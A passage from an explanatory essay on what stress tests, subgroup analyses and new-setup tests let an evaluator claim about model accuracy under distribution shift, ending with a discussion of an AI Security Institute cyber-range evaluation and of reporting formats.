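When the line holds, an evaluator can expect the model with the best reference score to stay near the top. But the evaluator can't predict that model's accuracy on the new data until somebody has tested several models there to estimate a and b. If b = 1, a model with 90% reference accuracy has a shifted accuracy of 84% when a = −0.3, but 61% when a = −1.

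The linear relationship between reference accuracy and accuracy under shift can also fail when the test images come from a new hospital. On the tumour-tissue images from WILDS, models with a reference accuracy of 95% scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% there. The variation remained high when Miller and colleagues averaged each model over ten training runs. Altering the training images greatly reduced the variation but did not eliminate it.

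Other methods estimate a model's accuracy from new, unlabeled inputs. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared such methods and found three datasets with changed subpopulations especially hard. On each, at most one method ranked the models with a rank correlation above 0.7, and many had negative correlations.

Accuracy on the line also makes it hard to tell whether one stress test predicts another, because both scores may follow reference accuracy. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) controlled for reference accuracy. They trained OPT and OLMo2 language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. During training, they repeatedly tested the models on the original dataset and seven others. They predicted each dataset's score from reference accuracy, then correlated the residuals between datasets. A residual is the amount by which a model did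 better or worse than predicted.

Correlations between scores on different test sets showed no consistent pattern. Scores on two test sets could correlate positively for one model and negatively for another, and larger models did not show stronger correlations. The test sets came from different sources, and none was a tail subset of the training data. Some of the variation between stages of training may also be noise, which would make any real correlation look weaker. Still, the result gives little reason to assume that a model that scores well on one unusual test set will score well on another.

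### Large groups in which better models do worse

Even when the overall correlation is strong, the relation can reverse within some groups of cases. Suppose model A has higher reference accuracy than model B, and the evaluator tests both on 1,000 patients at a new hospital.

| Patients | A correct | B correct |
|---|---|---|
| Group of 700 | 490 (70%) | 518 (74%) |
| Other 300 | 285 (95%) | 225 (75%) |
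| All 1,000 | 775 (77.5%) | 743 (74.3%) |

One model can be better than another overall but worse for a group that makes up 70% of the patients. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such groups in seven test settings. They trained up to 4,200 models per dataset, recorded which shifted examples each model got right, and looked for the subset where accuracy correlated most negatively with reference accuracy. They then checked the correlation on models not used in the search.

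On chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation was 0.86 over all 71,433 images but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. The largest subset with a correlation below −0.3 made up about half of a collection of online comments and 40% of the tissue images from one hospital, but only 6% of a collection of drawings. In MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, co-author Marzyeh Ghassemi says that the best model on average could be the worst for 6–75% of the new data. Those percentages match the sizes of the subsets with a negative correlation. Better models tended to do worse on these subsets, but the best model did not necessarily come last.

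The usual ways to choose a hard test would have missed these subsets. Salaudeen and colleagues found a correlation near zero on the examples that models most often got wrong, and often a positive one on the examples farthest from the training data. The likely cause of the reversal is a shortcut, a feature that goes with the right answer in the training data but not in part of the new data. Choosing examples by difficulty or distance does not identify the images on which a shortcut fails, such as infrared photographs for a wildlife classifier that relies on daylight.

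The researchers chose the subsets using the models' results, so a model's accuracy on them is not an ordinary estimate of its accuracy overall. Checking the subsets on separate models, including models of a different architecture, makes it unlikely that the reversal is an accident of the models used in the search, but the check uses the same images. To know whether new patients would show the same reversal, an evaluator would need a rule that identifies the group in advance. In the X-ray subset, 68% of patients had certain pleural conditions, compared with 61% overall, but that difference is too small to define the group.

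### Tests of intermediate difficulty

Some recent tests aim for a middle ground between tiny alterations and a completely different dataset. In *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone*, Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale (2026) start with a caption such as "a photo of a dragonfly". A language model adds an unusual object, property or setting, and a filter rejects captions that another language model scores as too improbable. An image generator makes pictures from the remaining captions, and an object detector rejects any in which it cannot find the dragonfly. From those that pass, they keep the picture on which a fairly weak classifier has the highest loss. They repeat the process up to three times, adding one change each time.

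Four ImageNet classifiers averaged 77.0% accuracy on the images after one round, 49.5% after two and 24.0% after three. Images generated from the plain captions lowered accuracy by no more than about one percentage point, so the images' artificial look does not explain the fall. The new images lay between the original photographs and collections of drawings and sketches, as measured by the features of an image-recognition network.

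Some apparent errors may be faults in the test. In a human check of 699 generated images, about 16% of those the detector accepted did not contain the named object. Keeping the image with the highest loss probably favours such cases, because the loss is high when an image labelled "dragonfly" contains no dragonfly and the classifier correctly does not classify it as one. The filter also lets through some odd scenes, such as a dragonfly surrounded by tiny orbiting planets.

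Intermediate difficulty does not make a test better at predicting results on other tests. Sivakumar and colleagues compared how far accuracy fell on their images and on existing test sets, but they did not check whether the models that did best on one also did best on the other. Their one result about transfer is discouraging. ResNet-50 models trained to resist tiny alterations or larger shifts did not do significantly better on the new images than a model with standard training.

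### The closest direct comparisons

Many studies that compare two kinds of unusual data use only one setup. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026), for example, tests models on a simple and a hard set of "out-of-distribution" images, but selects both from existing public data.

*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) provides the closest direct test. It measures worst-case subpopulation risk, the highest average loss over all subgroups that make up at least a share α of the data. If μ(Z) is the expected loss for cases with attributes Z, such as region and year, this risk is the average of μ(Z) over the share α of cases where it is highest. For example, if four equally common groups have expected losses of 1, 2, 3 and 6, the ordinary average is 3, but the worst-case risk at α = 50% is (3 + 6) / 2 = 4.5.

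They applied this measure to four models that classify land use in satellite images, using validation images from 2003 to 2013, and then tested the models on images from 2016 to 2018.

| Model | Average loss, 2003–2013 | Average loss, 2016–2018 | Accuracy, 2016–2018 | Accuracy in Africa, 2016–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-FT | 2.78 | 2.84 | 56% | 38% |
| DenseNet ERM | 2.78 | 3.50 | 53% | 33% |
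| DenseNet IRM | 2.44 | 2.94 | 51% | 31% |
| DPN-68 | 2.75 | 3.55 | 53% | 31% |

An evaluator who went by average loss on the old images would have chosen DenseNet IRM. But CLIP WiSE-FT, which had the lowest worst-case risk in the stress test, did best on the later images.

With only four models, a measure with no predictive value would still pick the winner a quarter of the time. CLIP WiSE-FT was also the only one pretrained on 400 million image-text pairs, which could explain both of its good results. The worst subgroup depends on each model's own losses, so the tail subset differed between models.

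Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, trained 3,456 chest X-ray classifiers on data from one source in Boston and tested them on data from other hospitals. They also measured the gap in error rates between groups of patients, such as those aged 18–40 and 80–100. Overall performance in Boston predicted overall performance elsewhere, but the gaps in Boston were much less reliable predictors of the gaps elsewhere. Across 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient group, the correlation between the two gaps ranged from 0.98 to −0.50. It was negative in five combinations and weakly positive in three more.

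The gap between two groups can change because the new setup affects them differently. In one example, a model trained on Stanford data wrongly classified sick men and sick women as healthy at almost the same rate. On the Boston data, that error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, a difference that testing only on Stanford data would have missed.

*UniTraj* (2024), a study of predicting vehicles' paths, grades cases by difficulty and also tests models across datasets, but it includes too few models to settle whether results on one kind of test predict results on the other. In one comparison, adding training data from other datasets reduced a model's error from 4.52 to 2.97 on cases of medium difficulty, but only from 4.25 to 4.20 on the hardest.

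## What each result allows an evaluator to claim

A stress test gives little evidence about how a model will perform on new equipment. For data from the old setup, simple arithmetic limits how badly a model can do on any subgroup of a given size, but no such limit exists for a changed setup unless the evaluator adds an assumption or collects new data.

### How the overall error limits the error in a tail

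Suppose a tail subset makes up a share a of the reference population, which is everything the old setup produces. The overall expected loss L is then a weighted average of the loss in the tail and the loss on the rest:

L = a × L_tail + (1 − a) × L_rest.

If the loss is never negative, the second term is at least zero, so

L_tail ≤ L / a.

A model with an overall error rate of 2% has an error rate of at most 0.02 / 0.05 = 40% on the most extreme 5% of cases. The rate reaches 40% only if all the model's errors are among those cases. This limit is loose, but the evaluator can calculate it without scoring the extreme cases separately.

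A stress test replaces the limit with a measurement. If the model's error rate in the tail turns out to be 9%, the same formula gives its error rate on the rest:

(0.02 − 0.05 × 0.09) / 0.95 = 0.016, or 1.6%.

An evaluator who knows that the error rate is 9% on extreme cases and 1.6% on the rest can predict the overall error rate if extreme cases become more common. If they grow from 5% to 20% of cases and nothing else changes, the overall error rate will be 0.2 × 9% + 0.8 × 1.6% = 3.1%.

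The limit weakens as the subgroup shrinks. For a subgroup of 1%, L / a is 200%, so the model could be wrong on every case in it. L is also an estimate. If it comes from 200 errors in 10,000 cases, the 95% confidence interval extends to about 2.3%, which raises the limit for the 5% tail from 40% to 46%.

In the channel-flow dataset, Saydam and Akgün removed the three tails before they drew the reference test set, so a model's score on that set is L_rest, not L. Suppose an evaluator holds out a 5% tail from a classification dataset in the same way and measures a 2% error rate on the remaining cases. The error rate on the tail could be anything up to 100%, so the overall error rate could be as high as 6.9%. The limit uses L, so the evaluator needs to measure the error rate on a random sample that includes the tail.

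### The worst subgroup of a given size

The evaluator may not know which subgroup to test. Worst-case subpopulation risk, the measure that Li and colleagues used to compare satellite-image models, covers every subgroup with at least a share α of the population. Formally, a distribution Q of the chosen attributes Z, such as age and region, counts as one of these subgroups if the whole population is a mixture of Q and something else:

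P = a × Q + (1 − a) × Q′, with a at least α.

The risk, W_α, is the highest average over these subgroups of μ(Z), the expected loss given Z.

Suppose the model with a 2% overall error rate has an error rate of 9% on 5% of cases, 5% on another 15%, and 1% on the remaining 80%. The worst subgroup that makes up 10% of cases contains all of the first group and an equal number of cases from the second, so its error rate is (9% + 5%) / 2 = 7%.

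| Minimum share α | Limit from the overall error, L / α | Worst-case risk over the three groups |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 9% |
| 10% | 20% | 7% |
| 20% | 10% | 6% |
| 50% | 4% | 3% |
| 100% | 2% | 2% |

The same quantity is known in finance as conditional value-at-risk, the average loss in the worst share α of outcomes. The identity is useful because it replaces a search over infinitely many subgroups with a search over one number, η:

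W_α = the minimum over η of { E[max(μ(Z) − η, 0)] / α + η }.

The minimum occurs where η is the value of μ(Z) that separates the worst share α from the rest. In the example with α = 20%, η can be 1%. The first group exceeds it by 8 points and the second by 4, so the expected excess is 0.05 × 8 + 0.15 × 4 = 1 point. Dividing by 0.2 gives 5 points, and adding η gives 6%, as in the table.

The evaluator can also set the highest acceptable loss and find the smallest share α* at which the worst-case risk does not exceed it. In this example, if the highest acceptable error rate is 6%, α* is 20%. The evaluator can then state that no subgroup defined by these attributes that makes up at least 20% of the population has an error rate above 6%. Li and colleagues call α* a certificate of robustness, and a smaller value is better.

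The result depends on the choice of Z. If Z includes both the full input and the label, a subgroup can consist entirely of the model's errors, and the worst-case error rate rises to L / α, capped at 100%. The first limit is therefore the worst case when someone may select cases by outcome. Including fewer attributes in Z lowers the worst-case risk but can hide a weakness. In a simulation by Li and colleagues, the labelling rule reverses for the highest 5% of values of one variable. An evaluator who left that variable out of Z could miss the group on which most models fail.

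Attributes can also matter in combination. For a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin, errors varied much more across combinations of age and race than across either attribute alone. Li and colleagues suggest basing α on the size of a group the evaluator wants to protect. In the warfarin data, the smallest racial group aged 50 or over made up about 5% of patients, so they set α at 5%.

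The evaluator has to estimate μ(Z), because the data contain only one loss for each case. Li and colleagues train a second model to predict the loss from Z on one part of the data, and average its highest predictions on another part. They then correct for the second model's errors in the worst group. Their bounds on the estimation error grow in proportion to 1 / α, so claims about small subgroups need far more data.

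Worst-case subpopulation risk supports about the strongest general claim an evaluator can make with data from one setup. The claim covers subgroups nobody thought to test, and any future mix in which no kind of case becomes more than 1 / α times as common as before. With α = 5%, for example, the hottest days could become up to twenty times as frequent. But the claim assumes that the expected loss for each value of Z stays the same, and a new sensor can change that loss.

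### Why no limit covers a changed setup

Suppose two factories have identical machines, sensors and records, and both replace their sensors. The first factory's new sensors are accurate, and the second's read 20% low. An evaluator who has only the old records calculates the same overall error, tail error and worst-case risk for both factories, for every α. But with the new sensors, the vibration alarm makes no errors in the first factory and misses half of all failures in the second.

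Any limit calculated from the old records has to hold in both factories, so it cannot be lower than the second factory's error rate. A third factory with the same records could install sensors with a reversed scale, which would make the alarm wrong about nearly every machine. The only limit on the error rate that holds for every possible sensor is therefore 100%. The formula L / a is also undefined here, because none of the old data was recorded with the new sensor, so a = 0.

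If sensors with reversed scales are rare and the last five replacements caused no trouble, an engineer has good reason to expect a small change. But that evidence comes from experience with other new sensors, not from the extreme readings of the old one.

Christiansen and colleagues prove that two such worlds can exist even if the input affects the outcome in the same way in both. In their example, a hidden variable influences both the input and the outcome. The old data show how much it contributes to each, but not its scale. The new setup makes the input proportional to the hidden variable. If each unit of input raises the outcome by 1, the outcome in the new data could rise by 2 per unit of input in one world and by 11 in another, even though both worlds produce the same old data.

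### What unlabelled data from the new setup can add

An evaluator often has new inputs before anyone has labelled them. These inputs would reveal some changes, such as a drop in all the readings, but they don't remove the basic problem. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, studied models that learn from labelled old data and unlabelled new data. They considered three assumptions that might make this work:

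1. The old and new inputs have similar distributions.
2. Some model of the kind under consideration has a low error on both setups.
3. P(y | x) is the same in both setups, as in covariate shift.

The first two together are enough. The third cannot replace either of them, and it adds nothing when both hold.

One of their examples shows how little the third assumption can guarantee. Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1. The old setup produces only odd multiples of 0.001, all labeled 0, and the new setup produces only even multiples, all labeled 1. Covariate shift holds because no input occurs in both setups, so they can't conflict on P(y | x). The two sets of inputs cover the same range almost equally, and every new input lies within 0.001 of an old one, so the new data would pass most coverage checks. Yet the accuracy of a model that always predicts 0 would fall from 100% in the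 old setup to 0% in the new one.

To prove that no learning method can avoid this, Ben-David and colleagues compare two worlds with the same old data and the same new inputs. Every new input has the label 1 in one world and 0 in the other. Whatever a model predicts, its error rates in the two worlds add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or higher. The theorem concerns training, but the same argument applies to evaluation, so an evaluator with these data cannot guarantee an error rate below 50% for any model.

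The error rate on a tail subset can reach the limit L / a. Suppose the old inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the correct label is 1 everywhere except between 0.85 and 0.95, where it is 0. The model can only predict 1 below a single cut-off and 0 above it. The best cut-off is 0.85, which makes the model wrong only on inputs above 0.95. Its overall error rate is therefore 5%, and its error rate on the top 5% of inputs is 5% / 5%, or 100%.

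Suppose a new setup produces only inputs above 0.95. If the labels follow the old rule, the model is wrong on every new case, as it was in the stress test. If the new setup labels all these inputs 0, the model is right on every new case, despite having failed every case in the stress test. Retraining on old data weighted to resemble the new inputs would reduce the error from 100% to zero in the first situation and raise it from zero to 100% in the second. An evaluator who has only labelled old data and unlabelled new inputs cannot tell which situation applies.

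When the first two assumptions hold, an earlier theorem that Ben-David and colleagues cite gives a usable limit:

new error ≤ old error + d + λ.

Here d measures how much the two input distributions differ, and λ is the lowest sum of old and new error that any single model of the chosen kind can achieve. If the old error is 2%, d = 0.04 and λ = 0.03, the new error is at most 9%. The evaluator can estimate d from unlabelled inputs, but needs labels from the new setup to estimate λ and must otherwise assume its value.

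Later work reached similar conclusions. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner found that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. They also describe settings in which unlabelled new data provably helps. Another common approach is to train a network so that its internal features have the same distribution in both setups. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* shows by counterexample that matching features and low error on the old data do not guarantee low error on the new data.

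### Assumptions that make a prediction possible

If the evaluator knows how the new sensor produces its readings, the old data can be enough to find the model's error rate with that sensor. For the vibration alarm, the evaluator would multiply every old reading by 0.8, run the alarm on the results and find the 10% error rate without installing any new sensors. This works if the machines stay the same, because the old readings equal the true vibration and the failures depend only on that vibration. It would not work for a new sensor that measured something the old one missed, such as the frequency of the vibration, because the old records contain no frequency data to convert.

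An evaluator can also assume that the relation between the model's inputs and the outcome is invariant. If a model uses only the direct causes of an outcome, the probability of the outcome given those causes stays the same when something else changes. Christiansen and colleagues give conditions under which old data are enough to find a model with nearly the lowest possible worst-case error, even if some causes are hidden. For new inputs inside the support of the old data, those data must determine the true effect of the inputs on the outcome. In addition, either every change considered must preserve the way hidden variables influence the inputs, or at least one change must remove that influence. For inputs outside the support, the effect's values inside the support must also fully determine its values outside, as they do when the curve is assumed to continue as a straight line.

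This kind of invariance does not help with a new sensor, because a vibration reading is not a cause of the failure. It also does not help with a new labelling rule, because the analysis by Christiansen and colleagues excludes changes to the process that produces the outcome.

Old data alone cannot confirm these assumptions. In *Causality and Generalizability*, Jakobsen (2021) makes the general point that inferring causal effects from observational data requires some unfalsifiable causal assumptions. However, the evaluator can test an assumption with a few measurements from the new setup. Attaching both sensors to a dozen machines would show whether the new one reads 20% low. This is much faster than waiting for enough failures to measure the alarm's error rate directly, but it checks only the sensor and not other factors, such as how staff respond to the alarm.

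### Two objections

A good score in the tail doesn't show that a model has learned the physics and will work under other conditions, even though the same equations apply in the tail as everywhere else. The equations guarantee correct labels wherever the solver works, but a model can match those labels without learning the equations. For instance, all 4,500 channel flows have the same inlet speed, so a model that ignores speed could score as well on every test in the dataset as one that handles it correctly. The two would differ only when somebody changed the speed.

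The equations also do not describe the instruments. If engineers train a model on simulated flows and then give it readings from real flow meters, the inputs will contain errors that the simulation left out. Still, the objection does identify a real advantage of simulators. An evaluator who knows the equations can change the inlet speed, run the solver and easily get correct labels for a new setup, which is a good reason to run a structural test rather than skip it.

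Structural tests cover only the setups that somebody tried, but intra-domain stress tests include no new setups. A structural test can refute the claim that a model works at every hospital, because a failure at one new hospital is enough. If the model works at the old hospital, no result on that hospital's data can refute the claim.

With several setups, the evaluator can put a number on what remains unknown. Suppose the evaluator draws k scanners at random from those in use and the model meets the required accuracy on all of them. With 95% confidence, the share of scanners on which it would fail is at most

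1 − 0.05^(1/k).

If a model succeeds on every new scanner in a random sample, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of scanners where it would fail is 95% after one scanner, 45% after five, 26% after ten and just under 5% after 59. One success therefore supports only a very weak general claim, and each further success strengthens it. Adding extreme images from the old scanner does not change the bound.

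### Matching the claim to the test

The table gives a claim that each kind of test supports and a tempting one that it does not. The numbers are invented.

| Test done | Sentence supported | Sentence not supported |
|---|---|---|
| Kept-in tail | "On the highest 5% of readings from the old sensor, the error rate is 9% after training on similar cases." | "The model can handle cases more extreme than any in its training data." |
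| Held-out tail | "After training only on readings up to 10 mm/s, the model has an error rate of 15% on higher readings from the old sensor." | "The model will have an error rate of about 15% with a new sensor." |
| Perturbation test | "Adding this type and amount of blur to the old images raises the error rate from 2% to 6%." | "The error rate will be 6% on a camera with a blurrier lens." |
| One new setup | "At hospital D in March, with its scanner, patients and staff, the error rate was 8%." | "The model works at new hospitals." |
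| Many new setups | "On ten scanners drawn at random from those in use, the average error rate was 6% and the highest was 12%." | "The error rate will not exceed 12% on any scanner." |

The sentences in the middle column are longer because they name the conditions. Shortening any of them to "the model is robust to out-of-distribution data" would remove the information a reader needs to decide whether the result applies.

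The table also applies to bad results. A high error rate on a held-out tail does not show that a model will fail with a new sensor, since the new sensor may rarely produce such inputs. But it may be a good reason not to use the model, because some machines will vibrate violently whichever sensor the factory buys. A poor score on a kept-in tail is a stronger reason, because the model failed even though its training data contained similar cases.

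An evaluator can show that a model is able to do something by finding one setup in which it succeeds. To show that the model will do so reliably elsewhere, or that it will never do something harmful, the evaluator needs evidence about the conditions in which people will use the model. A recent test of hacking ability by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) illustrates the difference.

### A harder network without defenders

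AISI tests whether AI models can break into cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. In April 2026 it reported that a model had completed an attack on a small, weakly defended network for the first time. It then built harder networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models compromised the hardest one, Zero Energy, in every completed run. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than the April network, and AISI did not deliberately plant a way in.

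This result strongly supports the claim that both models, with their safeguards disabled, can compromise a hardened network of this kind when nobody is defending it. The task was much harder than the one in April, and the models succeeded without human help.

The result doesn't show how often the models would succeed against a real company. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the differences from a real company's network that AISI points out. The test network had automated protection, but no people or AI systems responded to the attack. It was small, had no real users and did not use the cloud services most organisations rely on. The models had a narrow goal, and a configuration error gave them a better starting position than AISI intended.

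The conditions of use include defenders who can disconnect a machine or change a password during an attack, so the same action by the model may have a different result. Making the network harder to enter does not test the effect of these responses. Two companies could have networks identical to Zero Energy, one with a team that notices intruders within minutes and the other with a team that never does. The models' perfect score on the simulated network would be the same evidence for both, although their actual risk would differ greatly.

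Some differences between the test and real use may make the test harder. Zorz also reports AISI's view that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the models' results. AISI had disabled the safeguards that the public versions have, so the score does not measure how those versions would perform either. The result is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on success against real organisations. To estimate that success, AISI would have to add active defenders and vary the type of network, and it would need several networks of each type to make a general claim.

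### What evaluators have to report

A reader can check a claim against the test only if the evaluator reports what changed. Existing reporting formats cover this unevenly.

Hupkes and colleagues designed an evaluation card for language research, on which the evaluator classifies each experiment by its motivation, the type of generalisation, the type of shift, the source of the shift, and the stage of training or testing at which the shift occurs. The source category is the most useful here because it has separate boxes for partitioned natural data and naturally occurring shifts.

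However, the card has no field for the device, the site or the people who assigned the labels. Suppose one evaluator tests a speech model on recordings from a new microphone and another tests it on recordings from a new call centre. Both could mark "practical", "domain" and "naturally occurring", and their cards might be identical. The omission is understandable in a format for text, but even in text evaluations, the annotators, the software that cuts long prompts and the tools available to the model can all change without appearing on the card.

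*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) is a catalogue for developers and auditors from Germany's Fraunhofer institute IAIS. Its assessment begins with a profile of the whole system, including its function and intended context of use. The catalogue then treats reliability in standard cases, robustness, the interception of errors and the estimation of uncertainty as separate risk areas. This makes it harder to present a good average score as evidence of robustness. But an evaluator could still group extreme inputs, artificial noise and a new camera under robustness. The evaluator should therefore report each of them separately, and compare the devices and sites in the test with the intended context in the profile.

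The EU's AI Act will require the data for high-risk systems to reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use them. The instructions for use will have to state the tested accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it, which could include a new hospital or scanner. These provisions do not require a separate score for each device or site, so a provider could comply with their wording and still publish one average over several scanners.

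An evaluator can fill these gaps with a short record for each test. For a stress test, the record should give the selection variable, the cut-off, the share of the reference population beyond it, and whether similar cases remained in the training data. For a structural test, the record should give the make, model and software version of each device, the sites and dates, who assigned the labels and under what instructions, and who acted on the model's outputs. It should also explain how the evaluator chose the devices and sites, and give the number of cases and the score for each. If the training data came from several devices or sites, the record should list those too, so that readers can tell whether "hospital C" was a new setup or a subgroup of the old one.
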